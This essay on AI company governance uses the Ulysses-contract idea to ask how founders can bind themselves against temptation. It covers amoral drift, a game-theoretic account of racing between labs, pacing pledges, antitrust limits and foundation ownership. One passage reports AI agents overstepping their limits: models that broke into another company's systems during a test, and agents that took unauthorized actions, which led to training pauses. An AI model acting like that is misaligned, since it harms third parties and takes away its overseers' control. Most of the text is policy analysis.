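Whoever can release a founder from the agreement has to decide whether to trust the founder's judgment at the time of signing or their judgment now that they want to escape it. Doctors face this choice with psychiatric Ulysses contracts. For example, a woman with bipolar disorder might have twice lost her savings during manic episodes. While she is well, she asks her doctor to admit her to hospital if she stops sleeping and starts giving money away, even if she refuses to go. Months later she stops sleeping and starts giving money away, but says she has never thought more clearly.

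The doctor has good reasons to follow the patient's earlier instructions. The patient has been through this before and described the warning signs accurately, including her own confidence. The episode will also end, and she can then say whether the doctor did the right thing. But suppose a recent blood test shows that a drug she had agreed to is damaging her kidneys, and she refuses it for that reason. She learned this after she signed, and it would be a good reason to refuse the drug whether or not she was ill. The doctor should respect that objection and still admit her to hospital.

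A founder who wants to launch is not ill, and no doctor can declare him unfit to decide. He probably knows much more about AI than he did when he signed. He may also never have faced this temptation before, and if so, he was guessing when he signed about what it would be like. The case for holding him to his earlier decision is therefore weaker than the case for holding a patient to what she decided when she was well. But a patient's contract mainly protects the patient, while a founder's protects many people who never agreed to take the risk. They have an interest in holding him to it even if he has sincerely changed his mind.

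Neither a founder's earlier judgment nor his later judgment has to prevail on every question. He can better judge how money and rivalry would affect him before he is under pressure, but he can better judge the technology later. Founders could therefore write down in advance the arguments they expect to find persuasive under pressure: that money is running out, that a rival is about to launch, or that the model is probably fine. The guardians can discount these arguments when they come up later, because the founders anticipated them. Evidence that a required test no longer works deserves more weight, because the founders did not have it when they signed.

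One way to help a third party apply this distinction is to set an **agreed trigger**, an event that loosens the rule when it happens. For example, a company might be allowed to drop a test once two outside laboratories have shown that models can cheat on it. This recreates the situation Amador and colleagues described, in which outsiders can verify the need and the trade-off disappears. But founders can only write triggers for events they can imagine, which may not include the most serious emergencies.

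**Outside assessment** can deal with surprises. The assessor only has to decide whether the founders have learned something important since they signed, not whether to launch. Even a good assessor will make many mistakes if most requests for release come from temptation. Suppose that founders across the industry make 100 requests, that 20 are based on real learning, and that an assessor judges 80% of each kind correctly. The assessor approves 16 of the 20 good requests and 16 of the 80 bad ones, so half of the approvals are wrong. That is still much better than approving all 80 bad requests, though it means refusing four good ones. Charging founders a fee for each request would make approvals more reliable if it discouraged a larger share of the bad requests than of the good ones. Like the trustees, the assessor needs to see the company's test results directly.

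An **expiry date** makes somebody reconsider a rule even if nobody has noticed a problem. It suits rules about particular tests, which go out of date quickly. It is riskier for the guardians' power, because founders who dislike them can wait for that power to expire. A safer version would require a review every few years and leave the guardians in place unless the review found a reason to change them. The company could also postpone any review that fell shortly before a major launch.

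None of these methods deals easily with a founder who says that a rival is about to launch. He could have predicted this when he signed, so it is not new information, and it is what a tempted founder would say. But it may also be true, and if the rival is less careful, a delay might leave the public in more danger than the launch would. Guardians who had agreed to ignore the argument would then be leaving the most important fact out of their decision.

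## The case that competition defeats any company's commitment

A founder who says that a rival is about to launch may be telling the truth. Some critics think this will be true so often that a company's charter hardly matters. A frontier company needs billions of dollars, scarce researchers and enormous amounts of computing power. The people who supply these want a return, and they can go to a rival to get it. On this view, the company ends up chasing profit however sincerely its founders bound themselves.

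### Amoral drift

In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term *amoral drift* for the way public companies shed their social commitments. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the Harvard Law Review, starts from their thought experiment. A bidder offers a high price for a "clean" company because he plans to make it "dirty" and more profitable. Suppose one shareholder would gain $10 by selling but would pay $50 to keep the company clean. If the decision were hers alone, she would refuse. But if there is only one chance in 10,000 that her choice will change the outcome, refusing is worth half a cent to her, so she sells. Directors who foresee this make the company dirty before a bidder can.

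Hart and Zingales's remedies all take power from shareholders, for instance by giving it to a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar, but the chapter argues that they guarded against the wrong people. As private companies, they had no scattered shareholders. The threat came from *superstakeholders*, the chapter's name for staff and suppliers who own a share of future profits and can also cripple the company by leaving.

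Employees paid only a salary tend to dislike risk, because they gain little if a gamble succeeds and could lose their jobs if it fails. But if a company takes a gamble that is equally likely to triple its value or bankrupt it, an employee with $1 million in shares would end up with $1.5 million on average. AI researchers also have little to fear from bankruptcy, because other companies are eager to hire them. Startups pay in shares because they have little cash, and the shares can become very valuable. OpenAI's staff sold some of theirs in February 2024 at a price that put the company's value at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

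Microsoft was the other kind of superstakeholder. It had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and observers believe much of this was credits for cloud computing. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would more or less stop if Microsoft cut off its servers. During the staff revolt of 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI, so the board faced pressure from the company's workforce and its main supplier at once.

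The chapter presents its account of that dispute as speculation. Staff who were loyal to Altman, or who thought the directors had behaved badly, might have made the same threat even if they had owned no shares.

It also considers two remedies. A company could give staff more shares if it met safety goals, with an outside body like Anthropic's trust judging whether it had. But shares that staff receive after three years won't restrain someone whose work might cause harm in ten. Alternatively, the company could pay its staff in cash by borrowing from lenders who accept low interest, on condition that the debt turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. But it would be difficult to find enough people willing to lend on those terms.

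Anthropic can now afford to pay far more in cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports from the company's October 2026 prospectus that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. But it had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, about six times as much as it held. A company with such large bills ahead can't let its revenue stall for long, no matter who elects its directors.

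The law professor Roberto Tallarita, who applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies in 2023, puts more emphasis on investors. He argues that they are unlikely to provide such large sums without asking for some control. Anthropic's sale of non-voting shares to Amazon and Google is a counterexample, since founders can set the terms when enough people want to invest. His other argument, which is harder to answer, is that even if a board were safe from investors, somebody would have to hold it to the mission, and no contract can specify which chief executive to hire or when to fire her. Founders could try to write a contract so strict that the directors' judgement hardly mattered, but Tallarita says a company bound that way couldn't compete at the cutting edge. If he is right, competition limits how tightly founders can bind themselves even at the beginning.

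Staff with shares don't always push for speed. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the American government to help build tools to slow AI development if necessary. On 24 November, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

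This is a problem for the superstakeholder theory, because these people should want a launch most. But telling a reporter about your doubts is easier than resigning over them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories of the July statement also said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". They could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still want their own employer to keep going until everyone did.

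### Why a race is different from a weak will

Suppose two AI companies each decide whether to be cautious or to rush, without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is your company's payoff, and the second is the rival's.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You are cautious** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **You rush** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival is cautious, you get 4 by rushing and 3 by being cautious. If the rival rushes, you get 1 by rushing and 0 by being cautious. Rushing is better for you in both cases, and the rival reasons the same way. So both rush and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been cautious. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline.

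Founders with present bias gain by binding themselves in advance because their will may weaken later. Founders in this race don't have that weakness, and would choose to rush even if they decided calmly, years ahead. If they bound themselves to be cautious whatever their rival did, the rival would rush, since rushing would give it 4 and caution only 3, and the founders would get 0. Without the binding, they would get 1. A guardian who cares only about caution would also leave them with 0.

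The result depends on a company doing well if it rushes alone. Suppose instead that rushing alone is worth only 2, because it might cause a disaster that ruins the company too. A company that expects its rival to be cautious then does best to be cautious as well, since caution by both is worth 3. Both might still rush, but only because they don't trust each other. How strongly competition works against caution therefore depends partly on how dangerous the companies think it is to rush.

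### A promise to match the rival

Founders can do better than binding themselves to unconditional caution. They can promise to be cautious if the rival is cautious and to rush if it rushes. If the rival believes this, it expects 3 from being cautious and 1 from rushing, with no chance of 4, so both companies are cautious.

You have to make the promise first, where the rival can see it. The rival then moves, and you respond once you know what it did. If the rival has already committed itself to rushing, or never hears of the promise, the promise can't influence it.

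The rival also has to believe your promise, and it has good reason to doubt it, because once it has been cautious, you would get 4 by rushing and only 3 by keeping your word. This is Kydland and Prescott's problem again, since the promise loses its value to you as soon as somebody has acted on it. A guardian can help founders in this race. Trustees who would stop the company from exploiting a cautious rival make the promise believable, and the founders gain because the rival is then cautious.

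The rival doesn't need to be certain that you will keep your promise. If it thinks the probability is *p*, being cautious is worth 3*p* to it and rushing is worth 1, so it should be cautious if *p* is more than one third.

You must also be able to tell what the rival did. Suppose the rival fully trusts your promise but could rush in secret, with a probability *q* that you don't notice and stay cautious. Rushing is then worth

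4*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q*

This is less than 3 only if *q* is below two thirds. If a lone rusher took the whole market and got 40 instead of 4, *q* would have to be below about 5%. The more a company can gain by winning outright, the more closely its rivals need to be able to inspect it.

A promise to match rivals' caution is harder to sustain when there are more rivals, because one reckless company can release all the others from their promises. If a company promises to be cautious as long as all five of its rivals are, and each rival has an independent 90% chance of being cautious, all five will be cautious only 59% of the time.

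### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a careful rival nears AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it instead. This clause, known as "stop and assist", is an early promise that depends on a rival's behaviour. It rewards a leading company for caution, because a careful leader no longer needs to fear that OpenAI will overtake it. The charter suggests a better-than-even chance that the rival will succeed within two years as a typical trigger.

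80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a November 2025 interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, reports that the clause survived the restructuring and remains binding. But the charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, and OpenAI can always say that a rival isn't close enough to AGI or careful enough. Amodei, the charter's main author, now runs Anthropic, which has perhaps the best claim to OpenAI's help. The two companies are still competing, so Anthropic would be unwise to plan on receiving any.

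Anthropic's first promise didn't depend on what its rivals did. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which set out the safeguards it would need for more capable models, the company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. In the game, this is a promise to be cautious even if the other players aren't.

Anthropic gave up the commitment in February 2026. Its revised policy separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told the magazine that making commitments alone made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic argued in the policy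 that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. In exchange, the company promised to publish more about the risks of its models and its plans for dealing with them.

The founders could have foreseen this argument in 2023, which is a reason to suspect temptation, but the argument may still be correct. The new promise suits a race better than the old one because it doesn't require Anthropic to stand still while rivals pass it. But it doesn't commit Anthropic to slow down whenever a rival does. A rival that slowed down might put Anthropic clearly ahead and so bring the promise into effect, but the rival couldn't rely on this, because Anthropic's leaders decide whether they are ahead and how great the risk is.

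In June 2026, Anthropic came closer to a matching promise. In an essay on AI systems that design their own successors, it wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same, as Lawfare quotes it. The words "we expect" make this an unenforceable forecast. Anthropic added that a pause by one laboratory "accomplishes much less" than a joint one, because it would only change who was in front, according to Dawn. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think Anthropic was genuinely calling for a slowdown.

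That summer, both companies partly slowed down. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic then disclosed it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. Anthropic had previously argued that it would not immediately need to pause if it followed its safety rules, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

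These pauses are evidence against the claim that no company can slow down alone. But they were short, covered only some of the training, and came after embarrassing failures that gave each company its own reasons to stop. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, then companies in democracies would agree on limits, and finally governments would coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. Mowshowitz likewise read the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would let the evaluators in but would not otherwise slow the frontier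 unless the rest of the industry did too.

A month later, the company went somewhat further. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The law that Amodei proposed at the same time would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how cautious he thinks Anthropic can be on its own. Short delays are also a sensible way to test whether rivals will follow, because a company that waits two weeks loses little if none do.

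Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors don't seem to have minded a short delay. But Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' pledges to slow down had unsettled some of their business customers.

### Can one careful company change the others?

Amodei's main answer to the pessimists is that a careful company can change what its rivals want to do, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says that once a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

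Suppose that a cautious company attracts better staff and more loyal customers, and that this adds *b* to its payoff in the game. If the rival is cautious, you now get 3 + *b* by being cautious and 4 by rushing. If the rival rushes, you get *b* by being cautious and 1 by rushing. If *b* is more than 1, caution is the better choice in both cases, and the companies don't need a promise, a guardian or an agreement to keep them cautious.

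The reward is probably large enough to motivate practices that require little sacrifice. In September, Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Amodei also points out that a White House accord recommended similar steps across the industry. Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit, because the Hugging Face incident gave everyone a reason to want more inspection. But inspection helps even if it slows nobody down, because it makes a company less likely to be able to rush in secret, which makes matching promises more realistic.

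Rivals have less reason to copy a practice that delays them by months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic is racing both to build superintelligence and to set an example, and encourages others to do both. He argues that this is a bad trade if its safety standards are too low. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. He also says that a company has more influence over the others when it leads, though it still has some from second place. This belief is convenient for a founder who wants to keep racing, because a company that expects to do good by leading can justify almost any launch as a way to stay in front.

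A bound company can also support laws that would bind its rivals. Such laws escape the dilemma more completely than setting an example does, because a rival that must be cautious can't get a payoff of 4 by rushing. A company that has already waited 14 days can also tell lawmakers from experience what it lost by waiting. Until the law passes, though, the company bears that loss alone.

### The antitrust obstacle

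The companies' simplest way out of the dilemma would be to sign an agreement, but American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

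Companies may each decide independently to slow down, even if they notice one another doing it, so the subscribers need to show an agreement. A matching promise makes independent decisions harder to distinguish from an agreement, because a company that publicly promises to slow down if its rivals do is making something like an offer, and a rival that then slows down might seem to have accepted it. The promise works in the game only if the rival sees it, but that visibility could become evidence against both companies in court.

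There are good reasons for legal suspicion of an industry-wide slowdown. A leading company that persuades everyone to slow down may keep its lead longer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, and objects to letting the industry police itself. Customers would also struggle to tell a delay for safety from one that spares the companies the expense of competing.

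Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's nonprofit directors might persuade their own company to wait, but they can't exempt an agreement with a competitor from antitrust law. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

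A law that required every company to slow down would avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with one another. But Anthropic wrote in June that a meaningful pause would need leading laboratories "in multiple countries", as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations. An American law could assure Anthropic that OpenAI would wait, but it would not stop a Chinese laboratory from training its next model.

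## What a structure would need in order to bind its founders

No founding document can stop a foreign rival from training its next model, but among companies that face the same competition, some structures will bind founders much better than others. One way to tell them apart is to list how a binding can fail. Ulysses's rope would have been useless if he had asked for it after the Sirens began to sing, if the crew had tied up someone else, or if he had kept a knife. Failures of this kind suggest nine tests.

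1. The founders set up the structure before the temptation was strong. People who are already tempted write weak rules or none.
2. It limits the founders' own votes and jobs. Otherwise it restrains only other people.
3. The founders can't undo it alone, and undoing it is slow, or costly in proportion to what is at stake. Otherwise they will undo it when they are tempted.
4. The founders don't choose, pay or dismiss the guardians, who might otherwise try to please them.
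5. The guardians' power covers the tempting decisions, such as releasing a model or raising money. A veto over anything else leaves the founders free.
6. The guardians get information without asking the founders, who could otherwise hide a problem from them.
7. The terms are public and someone outside the company can enforce them, in case the guardians give in too.
8. The founders and staff can't leave and rebuild the company elsewhere, free of the rules.
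9. Nobody who can release the founders gains from giving in.

### Acting early and giving up control

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's managers had since spent years negotiating for more independence. One idea was a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because the founders thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google called off the talks that spring. It could refuse because it owned DeepMind, whereas before the sale it had needed the founders' agreement. Even if the talks had succeeded, the new structure might have restrained only Google and given the founders more power.

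Elon Musk's company xAI adopted a public-benefit structure at its founding in 2023, but one that was easy to drop. It incorporated as a Nevada benefit corporation, that state's version of a public benefit corporation. Stockholders can vote to end this status, so it doesn't bind a founder who controls enough votes. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, about fourteen months after incorporating. The change went largely unnoticed for more than a year, during which Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, grouped xAI with OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had designed their structures partly in response to concerns about AI safety.

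Danish founders can give up far more by transferring their company to an enterprise foundation, a nonprofit that owns a controlling stake in a business. Carlsberg, the brewer, and Novo Nordisk, which makes diabetes and obesity drugs, both belong to foundations of this type. Ørberg, Lilja and Hansen (2024), in *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe*, explain that Danish law requires a foundation to be "irrevocably separated from the founder", so the founder can't take the company back. Founders and their relatives may sit on the foundation's board, but together they can't hold a majority.

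A Danish founder can reserve the right to approve certain decisions, such as the sale of a particular asset, but may lose that right if circumstances require it and the supervising authority agrees. The founder has no veto over changes to the foundation's purpose. According to the law firm Horten's *Experience and expertise within funds, foundations and self-governing institutions*, such changes need a public authority's approval and are very difficult to make unless the foundation can no longer achieve its purpose. Eldar and Ørberg note in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* that donors in Denmark can sue a foundation that neglects its purpose, so a founder who gave the company away can help enforce the arrangement but can't cancel it.

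Other countries are more lenient. In Germany, as Eldar and Ørberg point out, a founder can be the only member of the foundation's board. Such a founder has given away the company's profits but still makes its decisions.

Patagonia, an American outdoor clothing company, is a less clear case. In 2022, the family of its founder, Yvon Chouinard, gave all the voting shares to the Patagonia Purpose Trust and the rest to a nonprofit that spends the profits on conservation. Fried and Reiter note that Patagonia has no investors, so the family wasn't taking power from anyone else. But the New York Times reported at the time that family members and their closest advisers would oversee the trust. The gift stops heirs from selling the company and keeping the money, but it does much less to restrain the relatives who run the trust.

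McCallum's objection to delegation, that it only moves the problem, applies to any founders who can take their power back. A fixed dollar penalty for doing so may deter them at first but lose its force as the company grows. A $10 million penalty is 20% of the value of a $50 million company, but only 0.001% of the value of a $1 trillion company. Founders could avoid this by agreeing to forfeit a fixed percentage of their shares. They could also require six months' notice of any change, since that delay stays the same as the company grows.

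### Guardians who can say no

Founders usually choose the first guardians, as Ulysses picked his crew, and this does little harm if they choose well. The danger comes later, if founders can replace the guardians, refuse to renew their terms or change their pay. Removing a guardian doesn't always take a formal power of dismissal. For example, Ben & Jerry's new owner disqualified the chair of the company's independent directors by changing the bylaws.

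Pay can influence guardians even if their jobs are safe. The European Law Institute's *European Enterprise Foundation Model Law* (2025), a set of draft rules for legislators, proposes a fixed fee for foundation directors who also sit on the board of the company the foundation owns, so that they would not earn more in a year when the company took a profitable risk. The draft also requires the foundation's board to have some independence from the company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation helped fund the project, so the rules may be fairly easy for large foundations to accept.

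Independent guardians still need power over the right decisions. At Cafédirect, a British fair-trade company that Eldar and Ørberg describe, a nonprofit holds a "golden share", which lets it veto fundamental changes that could weaken the company's commitment to ethical sourcing. That protects Cafédirect from a new owner who wants to abandon fair trade. But an AI company can release a dangerous model without changing its charter, so a veto over charter changes wouldn't stop it.

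Guardians who can replace the chief executive have some influence over every decision, but dismissal is a clumsy way to stop a launch. They must either accept the launch or start a crisis, and many will accept it. A right to delay a launch would let them object without dismissing anybody. They also need a say in fundraising, because the company has to repay each new investor or supplier and may need the next launch to do so.

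Guardians can't use any of these powers well if they don't know what is happening. The Novo Nordisk Foundation employs a couple of hundred people, many with expertise in medicine or biotechnology, so it doesn't have to rely on the company's account of a drug. Its board includes former Novo Nordisk executives, who know what to ask but may also think like the managers they oversee. Guardians of an AI company would similarly need to receive safety results directly, have staff who can interpret them, and give worried employees a way to contact them.

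### Enforcement, departure and release

In Denmark, anyone can read an enterprise foundation's statutes in a public register, and the authorities can remove board members who break the law. But Eldar and Ørberg note that European supervisors generally can't overturn a company's business decisions. An official with similar powers over an AI company could act if its guardians ignored their duties, but would have little say in judging whether a particular model was safe, so that judgement would still fall to the guardians.

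No document can stop founders and staff from leaving. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, which doesn't enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. Founders can still make leaving less useful by ensuring that the company keeps the models, the data and the contracts for computing power, so that people who leave have to start again. If that takes a year, leaving won't help them match a launch that a rival has planned for next month.

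This protection is much weaker if another company already has the computers and is willing to hire everyone. Fan and Nguyen recount how OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and he returned five days later, after Microsoft offered to hire the company's staff.

Whether it is safe to let someone release the founders from their commitment depends on which temptation the founders fear. Investors are a poor choice to hold that power when a launch is lucrative, but they might refuse to release a founder who wants to launch a model mainly for fame, because his fame is worth little to them.

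### Which tests are essential

A structure can't bind founders if they give nothing up, if they can quickly take back what they gave up, or if the guardians have no power over the decisions that tempt the founders. The structure also has to exist before the decision it is meant to govern, but even a ten-year-old company can still bind itself before next year's launch.

Other conditions matter more in some cases than in others. Publishing the terms matters mainly to founders who want staff and lawmakers to rely on their promise. Guardians can go to court themselves if the law gives them that right, so an outside enforcer matters most when the guardians have stopped trying to enforce the terms.

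Several of the tests do not indicate whom the founders want to restrain. The last column of the table shows how founders would see each condition if they wanted only to keep investors from taking control.

| Condition | Importance for self-binding | Would founders who only fear investors want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Set up early | Essential, for each decision it covers | Yes, before investors can demand better terms |
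| Limits founders' votes and jobs | Essential | No |
| Founders can't undo it alone or quickly | Essential | No |
| Founders don't choose, pay or dismiss guardians | Protection from dismissal is essential, and the rest helps | No, they would prefer allies they could replace |
| Covers launches and fundraising | Essential | Yes for fundraising, but they would rather decide on launches themselves |
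| Guardians have their own information | Helps a great deal | No |
| Public terms and an outside enforcer | Helps | Yes, if the enforcer acts against investors |
| Nobody can rebuild the company elsewhere | Helps | Yes for staff, but not for themselves |
| Nobody with a release gains from giving in | Essential if the holder shares the founders' temptation | They would deny investors a release but might keep one |

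The strongest evidence that founders meant to bind themselves is that they gave up votes they would otherwise have kept, along with the power to replace the guardians. Even then, they may not have intended the structure to restrain them, since Elster's distinction between a rule's effect and its motive implies that a rule can bind people without having been adopted for that purpose.

Eldar and Ørberg would give less weight to independence from founders. They argue that the law focuses too much on founders and donors and too little on outside investors, because donors with no financial interest in a company usually share its mission. This is sensible advice for keeping investors out. Better Society Capital, a British social investment company they use as an example, caps commercial investors' voting stakes at 5%. But founders who want to bind themselves doubt that their own commitment will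 last, and a cap on investors' votes won't stop a founder who has no shares but still wants to win a race.

A company can pass most of the tests and still fail to restrain its founders, because guardians have to succeed at several steps in a row. To stop a dangerous launch, they must hear about it in time, have the power to block it, be willing to use that power, and stay in office long enough for their decision to count. If they have a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, given that they succeeded at the earlier ones, they will stop about 66% of dangerous launches. If managers hide problems so well that the guardians have only a 10% chance of hearing in time, the figure drops to about 7%, and perfecting the other steps would raise it only to 10%.

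### What foundation-owned companies can teach

The best evidence that a founder's arrangements can last comes from Denmark. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with tens of thousands of others, using data from 2003 to 2012. They estimated that a foundation-owned company had a 30% chance of surviving for more than 40 years, while other companies had a 10% chance.

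Part of the gap exists because a company may be about 30 years old when its founder hands it to a foundation, so companies that fail before then never count as foundation-owned. The researchers therefore also compared only companies that had reached age 30. By age 60, 80% of the ordinary companies had gone, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones.

Even this comparison doesn't prove that foundations keep companies alive. The foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees, against 38 for the comparison group, and founders may choose this form of ownership for companies that are already stable. The researchers found no significant difference between foundation-owned and family-owned companies in how often they closed or disappeared in a merger. *Corrigendum* (2019) adds that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped fund the research.

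A company can also survive without keeping to a mission. Eldar and Ørberg distinguish two reasons for a nonprofit to control a company. It may want income to spend on good causes, in which case the company can behave much like its competitors. Or it may want the company itself to do good, even if that costs money. The Novo Nordisk Foundation mainly wants income, and uses its dividends to fund medical research and humanitarian work. The Norwegian foundation that owns DNV, which certifies ships and energy equipment, wants the company to set high safety standards where regulation is weak. Patagonia combines both aims.

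Novo Nordisk shows how patient an income owner can be. In the 1990s and 2000s, drug companies were merging and Novo Nordisk was losing market share in diabetes treatments. The board of the Novo Nordisk Foundation opposed any sale without clear evidence that it would leave the foundation significantly better off. The company kept working on GLP-1 drugs, although competitors including Roche and Eli Lilly had dropped similar projects because of severe side effects. That work led to Ozempic and Wegovy, and Novo Nordisk became Europe's largest drug company. The foundation resisted a quick gain, as founders who bind themselves hope to do, but it was holding out for a larger profit later, which the company's investors also wanted.

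An income owner may also have good reasons to sell. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, sold the last of its shares in its drug company in 1995 because its trustees thought a wider range of investments would better serve its charitable work. In July 2002, the trustees who controlled Hershey, the American chocolate company, announced a similar plan. Their trust funds a school for children in need. According to a 2008 study by law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on the news.

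Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, opposed the sale because he thought it would harm the local community. He persuaded a court to block it temporarily, and the trustees gave up in September. The share price fell back to $65. Klick and Sitkoff concluded that the attorney general had not helped the children the trust was supposed to serve. The case shows that an outside enforcer can be effective but may protect something other than the mission.

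Guardians of an AI company have a harder job than income owners, because they may have to refuse profit altogether. Regulators will also find it harder to check their work, because no figure measures a company's caution the way figures measure inflation or dividends. By contrast, when 64.4% of Danish enterprise foundations paid out nothing in 1982, anyone with the accounts could see the failure. Denmark then passed a law on distributions, and regulators enforced it. In one case, they found that a company had paid out only 6% of its surplus, and told the foundation that owned it to use its influence to get more.

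Eldar and Ørberg think certification can work for some missions. An official can check whether a community lender lends to poor people, but it is harder to check whether a company is developing AI responsibly. They therefore call for stricter oversight of mission-led companies, especially those with outside investors, in *Is It Really About Purpose?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025), a shorter version of their argument.

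AI companies also differ in that they have needed enormous sums from outside, while Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership suits companies that can pay for much of their own growth. Fried and Reiter leave most of the famous examples out of their comparison because Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia have no investors, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk have investors whose interests largely match those of the controlling trust or foundation. The long record of foundation ownership therefore contains very few companies that took investors' money and promised to put another goal ahead of investors' interests.

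The Danish legal methods are still useful because they show that a founder can give up control for good and that a public authority can supervise the people who take over. But they won't protect a mission if the guardians have their own reason to want more profit. Eldar and Ørberg argue in *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that OpenAI's 2025 restructuring made it mainly an income-generating company, while Anthropic still exists primarily to pursue its mission. A foundation that plans to spend AI profits on curing diseases can regard almost any lucrative contract as good for humanity. Its directors may then feel the same temptation as the founders, even if they own no shares and nobody can dismiss them.

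## How OpenAI's structure measures up

OpenAI's leaders loosened its structure in 2019 and again in 2025, both times when they needed large amounts of money. In 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California kept them from ending the nonprofit's control altogether. Between those two changes, the nonprofit's directors tried and failed to dismiss the chief executive. That attempt is the only full test so far of a guardian's power at an AI company.

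### From charity to capped profit

OpenAI's terms were strictest at the beginning, when investors had no say in them. Fried and Reiter quote the 2015 nonprofit's aim of benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

In 2019, with donations falling short and Microsoft ready to invest $1 billion, the directors moved the business and its staff into the for-profit arm and dropped the words about financial return from the mission statement. OpenAI warned investors that they could lose everything and would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

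The directors also capped what investors could earn. OpenAI announced a limit of 100 times the investment for the first round, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit.

The cap did not reduce ordinary temptations. If a risky launch would raise the return on a $10 million investment from 20 times to 60 times, the investor would gain $400 million with or without the cap. Only an investor already at the cap would gain nothing from another launch. The cap therefore mainly weakened the desire to win everything, which matters if one company might build AGI before the others. It did not affect Altman's temptations, since he held no shares.

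Musk later argued in court that Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 had removed the cap, according to the Daily Journal. Fried and Reiter date its removal to the restructuring of October 2025, and think SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made new funding conditional on the removal. The nonprofit would have received every dollar above the cap. After the restructuring it owned 26% of the company, so it could expect 26 cents of each such dollar.

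### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023, the nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outsiders were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They did not need the investors' permission. As far as Fried and Reiter can tell, the directors' only obligation was to the mission.

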